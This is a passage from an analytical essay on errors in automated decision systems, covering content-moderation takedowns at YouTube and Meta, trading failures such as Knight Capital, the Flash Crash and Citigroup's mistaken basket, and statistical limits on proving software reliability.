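YouTube's choice may still have been right. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) describes the alternative as leaving more rule-breaking videos online. Removals for child safety also doubled. Even if YouTube had wrongly removed ten times as many videos as it reinstated, about 86% of its removals would have been correct. Whether the extra removals did more good than harm depends on how many people would have seen those videos, and YouTube gave no estimate of that.

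By the third quarter of 2022, removals had fallen to about half their peak. People appealed more often than in 2020, but only one appeal in nine succeeded. This is consistent with better decisions, though stricter reviewers would produce the same numbers.

### Meta's narrower enforcement in 2025

Meta reduced its automated enforcement in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the change in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Its software would now search mainly for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also require a higher level of confidence before its software removed a post.

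In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by roughly 50% from the previous quarter. The error rate per removal has changed less and was still about one in ten in late 2025. Measured from the midpoint of Kaplan's range of 10% to 20%, that is a fall of about a third, so halving the number of mistakes would also require about a quarter fewer removals. This estimate is rough because the 50% figure covers the United States and the others cover the whole world. But part of the drop in mistakes evidently came from removing less content, a change Meta could make within weeks.

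Reducing wrongful removals can leave more rule-breaking posts up. Meta measures these by *prevalence*, the share of content views that go to such posts. On Facebook, prevalence rose in the first quarter of 2025 from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content. Meta attributed the first increase to a burst of bullying and harassment posts in March, and the second partly to more people sharing violent content and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

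Views of violent content rose by two or three in every 10,000, more than a third of the earlier level, on a service that people use billions of times a day. Meta's change almost certainly reduced the harm from wrongful removals, but its figures aren't enough to determine whether total harm fell. That would require comparing the harm of a wrongly deleted post with that of an unwanted view of a violent one.

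### Automated moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to record each of their restrictions in a public database, with reasons, and to publish summary reports. For the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million database entries from eight large social media platforms. TikTok marked about 91% of its entries as fully automated. X marked almost none, although it reported acting on nearly all of the content the day it was posted, which the researchers find implausible for human review. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but marked no database entries as fully automated.

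The table's estimates of wrongful actions combine the number of actions platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules with the precision they reported for their automated systems.

| | Actions in the database | Actions in the summary report | Reported precision | Implied wrongful actions, from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 96% | 6.9 million |
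| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 97% | 1.7 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 96% | 7.4 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 97.6% | 6.2 million |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 86% | 4.1 million |

The last column adds up to about 26 million wrongful actions in six months, before any appeals. This figure is rough because people were involved in some of the actions and the platforms calculated precision themselves. If one in ten Facebook removals were a mistake, as Meta estimates worldwide, Facebook's total would be about 17 million, well over twice the number in the table.

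Even the volume is uncertain, though it ought to be the easiest of the four factors to measure, since a computer records every action. YouTube reported about 176 times as many of these actions in its summary as in its database entries, and TikTok reported about 1.5 times as many. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is closer to the truth.

Appeals also suggest that there are many errors. According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of contested decisions, which comes to about 50 million reversals in two years.

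### The harm of one wrong takedown

Most wrongful Content ID claims probably do little damage. Rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue in over 90% of claims in 2024 and 2025, so the video usually stayed online. Most videos earn very little, and many uploaders never meant to earn anything.

The benefits are also substantial. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid rights holders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue from claimed videos. Without the option to collect that revenue, some owners would have demanded removal, and uploaders and viewers would have lost the videos. Some of that money must have come from wrongful claims, so not all of it counts as harm prevented.

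Content ID also misses a lot. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised copies that together drew more than 250 million views. More than 200,000 people watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time of its release in May 2025. A YouTube spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that count doesn't show what share of the pirated films the system caught.

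Even if the average loss per error is small, some people can lose a lot. Suppose that 1% of the 2025 claims, or 25 million, were wrong, and that the 8.7 million successful disputes all corrected real errors. About 16.4 million errors would remain. If each cost the uploader $1, the total would be about $16 million. But if one in 10,000 of them also cost someone $20,000 in lost income, those 1,600 or so cases would add about $33 million, twice that total.

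The 1% and both costs are invented, but large losses do occur. US prosecutors charged two men in 2021 with taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue through false claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. For someone who earns a living from a channel, a block can also do most of its damage before the dispute ends. A video about last night's match has few viewers left after 30 days. A successful dispute may then restore the video but not the income, so the correction hardly counts towards the catch rate.

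Some of the most serious losses fall on people who have never used the platform. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content cited in its reports, mostly as evidence of abuses, and found that 619, or 11%, were no longer available. Some uploaders may have deleted their own posts, but platforms also remove footage of atrocities under their rules on terrorism and violence, and software has trouble telling whether a killer posted a video to boast or a witness posted it as evidence. During YouTube's shift to automation in 2020, removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in one quarter to 921,000 in the next.

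An appeal is little use if the witness who filmed a massacre has since died or fled, and investigators can't ask for a video that the software removed before anyone saw it. Even without more accurate software, platforms could reduce this harm by keeping removed footage in a closed archive and letting courts and investigators request it. Wrongly removed evidence would still be hidden from the public, but it wouldn't be destroyed.

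## Algorithmic trading incidents: one fault repeated at speed

YouTube can undo thousands of wrong Content ID claims by deleting one bad reference file. A faulty trading program can send thousands of wrong orders in a few seconds, and the firm that runs it usually has to pay for whatever the program buys by mistake.

In *algorithmic trading*, software decides when to send an order to an exchange, at what price and for how many shares. People used to do much of this work. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) gives the example of a pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares. The fund might hire a broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, who bought a few shares at a time to avoid driving up the price. Software can split up the order the same way for less money.

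Automation also increased the number of decisions. The exchange handled about 35 electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) a minute for the average large company in early 2001, and about 250 at the end of 2005. The value traded per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100.

The first premise of the offset claim is that the software errs less often than the people it replaces. The official findings on the incidents below can't confirm or refute this, because they include no error rate for human traders, or for the software on an ordinary day.

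### Correlated errors and very bad days

Suppose a firm sends N orders a day and each has a probability e of being wrong. The expected number of errors is Ne, however the errors are related to each other. The *variance* measures how widely the daily count varies around that average, and its square root is the standard deviation. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two orders. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the orders are always right or wrong together. Then

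Var = N e(1 − e)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Each order contributes e(1 − e) to the variance, which gives the first part of the formula. There are also N(N − 1) ways to pick one order and then a different one, and each adds ρe(1 − e). Because the number of pairs grows with the square of N, even a tiny correlation matters when volume is large. The table assumes that 1% of orders are wrong.

| Orders a day | Expected errors | Standard deviation if ρ = 0 | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
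|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 9,950 |

If errors are uncorrelated, a larger volume makes the number of errors more predictable, since the standard deviation falls from 10% of the average to 1%. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays about as large as the average.

An occasional fault can produce this correlation. Suppose the software gets 0.9% of orders wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a fault raises the rate to 10.9%. The average is still 1%, and ρ is 0.01. At 10,000 orders a day, the firm has about 90 errors on an ordinary day and about 1,090 on the bad one. If the errors were independent, even a day with 150 of them would occur less than once in 100,000 days.

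Total harm, averaged over many days, is the same in both cases if every error does the same damage, which is unlikely in trading. A hundred mistaken orders may cost a firm very little, but a million can move prices against it and use up its capital.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, traces the failure back nine years:

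1. Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill them. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
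3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
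5. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders after the customers' orders were full.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

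The average loss was about $115 per trade, so the damage came from the number of trades. An audit of earlier orders would not have revealed the defect, because the faulty code was last used before the defect was introduced. A second technician could have found the missing code by checking eight servers.

Knight also missed warnings on the day. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails referred to SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

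After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing linked that limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and its reports became late and inaccurate at high volume, so inspection got worse just as the number of errors rose sharply.

Knight's technology staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, so the old Power Peg code handled flagged orders there too, and more customer orders set off the same fault. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

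Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real price quotes. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. At one such loss every two months, Knight would have taken about ten years to lose as much as it did on 1 August 2012.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case the SEC brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

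### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

Knight's losses came from its own defective program, whereas the programs involved in the Flash Crash two years earlier belonged to many firms and may all have worked as intended.

The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture dropped from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

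The market was already under strain from the European debt crisis, according to a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Several million of these contracts were traded on a typical day, so the order was at most a few per cent of daily trading.

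High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers. But when trading volume rose, the selling program sold faster. Under such a rule, a program can sell more simply because buyers are reselling what it has already sold. Suppose a program sells one contract for every ten that trade. If 1,000 contracts trade in a minute, it sells 100. If the buyers then trade the same contracts among themselves and volume doubles, the program sells 200 the next minute, even though no new buyers have appeared.

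As buyers in the Flash Crash took on more risk, they wanted lower prices to keep buying. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* attributes the speed of the fall partly to these firms' generally similar algorithms, which made their behaviour strongly correlated. A firm that stops buying in a falling market may be acting sensibly, but when most firms stop at once, almost no buyers are left and the price can fall to one cent.

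In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders with no intention of trading. They said he had placed large sell orders well away from the current price.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They reconstructed the full list of waiting E-mini orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and later price movements. They consider the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They can't rule out that some firms' programs reacted to Sarao's orders, because outsiders can't see those programs.

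Aldrich and colleagues also found a possible cause that earlier investigators had missed, though they treat the finding as preliminary. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, and the delay grew to 90 seconds. At that point the system began to label the reports as delayed, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices they saw, or the frantic trading may have caused the delay.

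The errors in the Flash Crash are hard to count because the seller's program followed its instructions, and many of the programs that withdrew presumably did too.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's incident began with a human mistake. A trader at its London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single instruction covering many stocks. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

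The table shows how the basket moved through Citigroup's systems. Its figures come from the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, fined the bank £27.8 million.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by fixed limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
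| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Only about 0.3% of the basket by value was sold, but that was 24 times as much as the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

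The trader looked at the total before sending the basket. The system should have calculated that total by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price data were unavailable, so it used −1 instead. The screen showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. The warning about the size of the whole basket also failed for lack of market data, displaying only a message that the system could not find the value. Two checks that looked independent failed at the same time for similar reasons.

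The other warnings were easy to miss because the system put 711 of them in one box and showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A final box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The software that carried out the sales worked as Citigroup expected. It spread each order over the rest of the day, which probably prevented a much larger loss. The trader noticed a problem after about 11 minutes and took about three more minutes, and several attempts, to cancel the order. By then the software had sold only a small part of the basket. A human broker would have sold even more slowly, and would presumably have phoned the client to confirm an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

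Nobody else at the bank stopped the sale. Because of staff leave, the desk that normally monitored such orders had handed the work to a second desk, which did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on the second desk phoned colleagues across the bank and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team used a system that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the second desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

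A second UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank a further £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

### What algorithmic trading saves investors

On most days no such accident happens, and algorithmic trading may make buying and selling cheaper. The usual measure of this cost is the *spread*, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers for a share and the lowest price a seller will accept. An investor who trades immediately pays roughly half this gap. For the largest companies in the study by Hendershott and colleagues, this half-spread averaged 3.67 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from 2001 to 2005, or about 1.7 cents on a $46 share.

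Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, but one trend need not have caused the other. To test for a causal link, the researchers used a change at the New York Stock Exchange, where clerks had been typing in the best prices by hand and could barely keep up. Between January and May 2003, the exchange switched to automatic quotes in batches, starting with a few stocks, so the researchers could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that were still waiting. The switch gave trading programs faster information, and message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50%.

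Spreads narrowed for larger companies. Smaller ones showed no significant effect, but the comparison was weak because most of them switched together at the end. The published version, *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011), also concludes that algorithmic trading improves liquidity, meaning the ease of trading without moving the price.

Spreads narrowed because firms that post prices for others to trade at lost less to better-informed traders, who profit by trading at out-of-date prices. In the 2007 draft, a typical increase in algorithmic trading reduced the part of the half-spread that reflects these losses by about 1.2 basis points for the largest companies, apparently because software withdrew old prices faster. The firms posting prices kept some of the gain, and their revenue per trade rose.

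This is good evidence about cost, and the staggered switch makes it much more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. But it comes from 2003, long before today's trading systems, and covers ordinary trading conditions. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who accept others' offers to slower traders who trade on a company's prospects. Growth in fast trading could therefore make trading cheaper on most days but a crash more likely.

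### A rough comparison of savings and losses

If algorithmic trading reduced the half-spread by one basis point, a little less than the 1.2 points above, investors who paid the half-spread on $200 billion of trades a day would save $20 million a day, or about $5 billion over 250 trading days. The E-mini alone often traded $200 billion a day around 2010, although the spread estimate comes from shares, not futures.

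| Incident | Loss to the firm | Days of savings to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, October 2011 | $7.5 million | 0.4 |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | $460 million | 23 |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | $48 million | 2.4 |

On these assumptions, the market would save enough in about five weeks to cover all three losses. If the true saving were a tenth of a basis point, or $500 million a year, one accident a year like Knight's in 2012 would cancel nearly all of it. The three incidents are not a complete list, but it would take many more to match the assumed saving of $5 billion a year.

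Both sides of this comparison overstate the effect on society. When Knight overpaid for shares, the sellers received the extra money. The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. The $460 million is therefore Knight's loss, and the net loss to society was probably much smaller. It would include the cost of cleaning up, the disruption to Knight's business and any trades that people avoided because they no longer trusted the market.

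The savings are partly a transfer too, since a narrower spread takes money from whoever would have earned the wider one. The $1 trillion in the Flash Crash is an even worse measure of harm. Most shareholders didn't sell during those minutes and had nearly as much wealth at 3 p.m. as before the fall. The losers were people who sold near the bottom, perhaps through automatic orders to sell if the price dropped.

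Ordinary investors in large companies have probably saved more from cheaper trading than they have lost in accidents like these. This is one of the stronger cases for the offset claim, although nobody has shown that the savings come from a lower error rate.

### Limits and kill switches

People can't review 1,500 trades a second, so trading firms and exchanges need automatic checks. The simplest is an *order limit*, which rejects an order that is too large, too far from the market price or a likely duplicate. Since July 2011 the SEC has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have such controls. Knight had concluded that it complied, but its review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The review didn't cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have exposed the fault,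 whatever its cause.

A limit also has to be low enough to stop mistaken orders. Citigroup's fixed limit was $2 billion for each stock in a basket, while the average order in the intended basket was worth about $166,000. The bank's New York desk had a $4 billion limit on the whole basket, and had first introduced one in 2013. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. Even so, a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, almost three times what the bank sold by accident in 2022, could still pass the basket limit.

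Temporary exceptions can also become permanent. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

A *kill switch* stops a program altogether when somebody presses it or when losses or positions pass a set level. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group but not for SMARS. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a kill switch connected to the account's $2 million limit would have stopped SMARS within about a second. At Knight's actual rate of loss per dollar of position, a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000.

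The calculation is crude, but it shows how much loss a single switch can prevent when all the errors come from one program. The switch has to act before the losses build up, which in this case happens too quickly for people to meet first.

### Trading halts and cancelled trades

Exchanges can protect the market when a firm's own controls fail. During the Flash Crash, the E-mini price fell by nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Then, at 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price began to rise almost immediately after the pause, and by 2:55 it had returned to its pre-crash level.

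The joint report and some later researchers credit the pause with starting the recovery. That is plausible, because even five seconds gives programs time to stop reacting to each other and new buyers time to come in. But the labels on the late trade reports appeared shortly after the pause, so the timing also fits the explanation that the labels started the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not enough to cause it. CME's system triggered 77 such pauses in 2010 across all its markets, eight of them in share-index contracts. Halts are therefore fairly routine, but it is much harder to establish how many of them prevented a crash.

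A safeguard that restricts prices can also do harm if a price has good reason to move. *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reports that participants at a roundtable criticised proposed restrictions for round-the-clock share trading, fearing they could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values. A price band is useful when it prevents a mistaken sale at one cent, but if it also prevents a justified overnight fall of 30%, the next buyer pays too much.

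The last resort is to cancel trades afterwards. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the crash. Cancellation works well for a share sold at one cent, which is clearly not a fair price. It helps far less when a program trades too much at ordinary prices. Of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the SEC lists only 37 in which Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Cancelling trades also hurts buyers who have already resold the shares.

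### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Some failures affect the systems around trading instead of the programs that send orders. In November 2025 a cooling fault at a Chicago data centre disrupted CME's markets and forced clearing firms, which guarantee and settle trades, to turn clients away (Clancy, 2025, *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*). Such an outage sends no wrong orders, but it can leave traders unable to exit a position.

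The second incident weakened inspection. *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool* (Clancy, 2026) describes how a power glitch disrupted a Nasdaq tool used to look for market abuse in the Asia-Pacific region. Nasdaq restored the alerts, but users said the tools for testing and adjusting them were still not working properly. When many firms rely on the same surveillance software, a single fault can lower the catch rate for all of them at once.

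Algorithms may have played a more direct part in India. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of the National Stock Exchange, blamed them for turmoil in the closing auction, which sets the day's final share prices. He said traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. But the exchange has an interest in blaming its customers' software, and if many programs handle an auction badly at the same time, the auction itself may need changing.

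## What a low average error rate says about rare, very large losses

The average error rate in a sample of ordinary decisions mostly reflects ordinary errors. If a system's worst errors are very rare, they may cause most of the total harm and still be missing from the sample. For example, an audit of Knight Capital's orders before August 2012 would have found nothing wrong with the code that later lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

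### An example with one very expensive error

In an invented example, software makes a billion payments a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Nearly all of these ten million errors cost $10 each to fix, but on average one a year causes $1 billion in losses. The ordinary errors cost $100 million a year in total and the large one costs ten times as much, so the average cost per error is about $110.

An auditor who examines a million payments finds about 10,000 errors. There is a 99.9% chance that none of them is the disaster, in which case the auditor estimates the average harm per error at $10, one-eleventh of the true average. If the sample includes the disaster, the estimate is about $100,000, roughly 900 times the true average.

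Now suppose that new software halves the error rate but makes the disaster twice as frequent.

| Per billion payments | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Cost of ordinary errors | $100 million | $50 million |
| Expected disasters | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of disasters | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Total harm | $1.1 billion | $2.05 billion |

An audit of a million payments from each system would clearly show that the new software makes half as many errors, but almost certainly not that total harm had nearly doubled.

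An average error rate is least useful where one decision can move a market or bring down a network. It is more informative where a single error can do only limited damage, as in mammography, where a misread scan harms one patient.

### The rule of three

A record with no disasters still gives some information. If each decision has a probability p of causing a disaster, and decisions are independent, the chance of n decisions in a row without one is

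(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If p is the disaster rate per decision, the chance of seeing no disasters in n decisions falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n decisions without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if n is above 30.

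One million decisions without a disaster put an upper limit of three in a million on the disaster rate, which allows for up to 3,000 disasters in the next billion decisions, though the true rate may be zero. But the payments example depends on the difference between one disaster per billion payments and two. Showing that the rate is no higher than one per billion would take three billion payments without a disaster. Software with a rate of exactly one per billion would have only a 5% chance of making that many without one.

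The rule can also overstate the risk when the limits for several risks are added together, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a payment passes through ten components, each used a million times without a disaster. Adding their individual limits of three per million gives 30 disasters per million payments. But if the combined rate were that high, the chance that all ten components would have clean records would be less than one in a trillion. The correct limit for the ten together is still about three per million.

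The rule requires independent events with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. Both conditions often fail. The payments software makes a million payments in about nine hours, so a million payments without an error might not include a bank failure, a year-end rush or a clock change. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, after a long error-free run, assuming independence can give the most optimistic conclusion that an assessor's prior beliefs allow.

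The probability also changes with the conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. They assume that difficult situations fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and that an assessor is 90% sure summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. A software update raises the same problem. Under the rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

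### Why testing can't prove extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. The volume of flying justifies such a strict limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

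In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for a single failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

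Running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote could make errors much rarer, but only if the programs seldom fail together. If each fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that even a century of testing could easily miss joint failures a thousand times as common as expected.

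Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a different route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, the probability that it runs for another u hours after t hours without failure is

t / (t + u)

The program therefore has only an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to have even that much confidence that it will do so for another billion.

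These limits are much less severe for software that testers can run faster than its users do. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that handles one case a day, but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. Benefit and loan decisions come closer to this than flight control does. But someone must know the right answer to every test case. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the simulation and its answer key are correct.

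### Prior evidence and safer design

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask how far such knowledge can reduce the number of test miles for a driverless car. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets a design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. The claim to prove is more modest, namely that its rate of fatal accidents is no higher than the human rate p. In the worst case consistent with this belief, a car that misses its goal is only just worse than p, which makes it hard to detect. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is then roughly

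θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

| Confidence in the design before road testing | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Not used (the rule of three) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

A strong prior belief cuts the distance by three quarters, so the reply is a serious one. But the 90% is hard to justify. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, an observer with no initial opinion would need to see a design method succeed eight times out of eight to be 90% confident in its next product. Each success would be an extremely reliable system, and somebody would have had to verify that reliability.

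An update weakens the evidence here too. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, because the assessor has no separate evidence that the new version meets the design goal.

The other reply is to design the system so that nobody has to prove such a low failure rate. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not allow claims of a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend using few enough interacting parts that engineers can analyse them mathematically.

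In the payments example, a separate control that stopped any chain of losses at $1 million would reduce the disaster's share of total harm to about 1%. Limiting losses is often more practical because a limit is easier to test than a rate of one in a billion. But the limit has to work when the main system fails. Two of Citigroup's safeguards failed together because both relied on missing market data.

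### When many organisations use the same model

A region that grows a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study a similar situation, in which many organisations use the same algorithm to make decisions. They prove that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In the model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

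In an invented case that uses one of their ranking models, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whoever hires them. The human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
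| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm hires better people with the algorithm, whether or not its rival uses it. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 6.17, compared with 6.21 if neither had. A second human evaluator sometimes spots a good candidate whom the first overlooked, but using the same ranking twice never corrects such a mistake. The overall result is worse even though each firm's tool errs less often and the number of decisions is the same.

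The loss in this case is under 1%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In one standard model it disappears, and under some assumptions firms do better by sharing a ranking. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided that no hire has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They find this reassuring, although the guarantee still allows a loss of up to half of that total.

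Applicants face a different risk, which is that every employer they apply to will wrongly reject them. Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply to the same three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 30,000 wrongful rejections, whether or not the employers make the same errors. If their errors are independent, all three reject about 100 of the same people. If they use the same software with the same criteria, all three reject the same 10,000 people.

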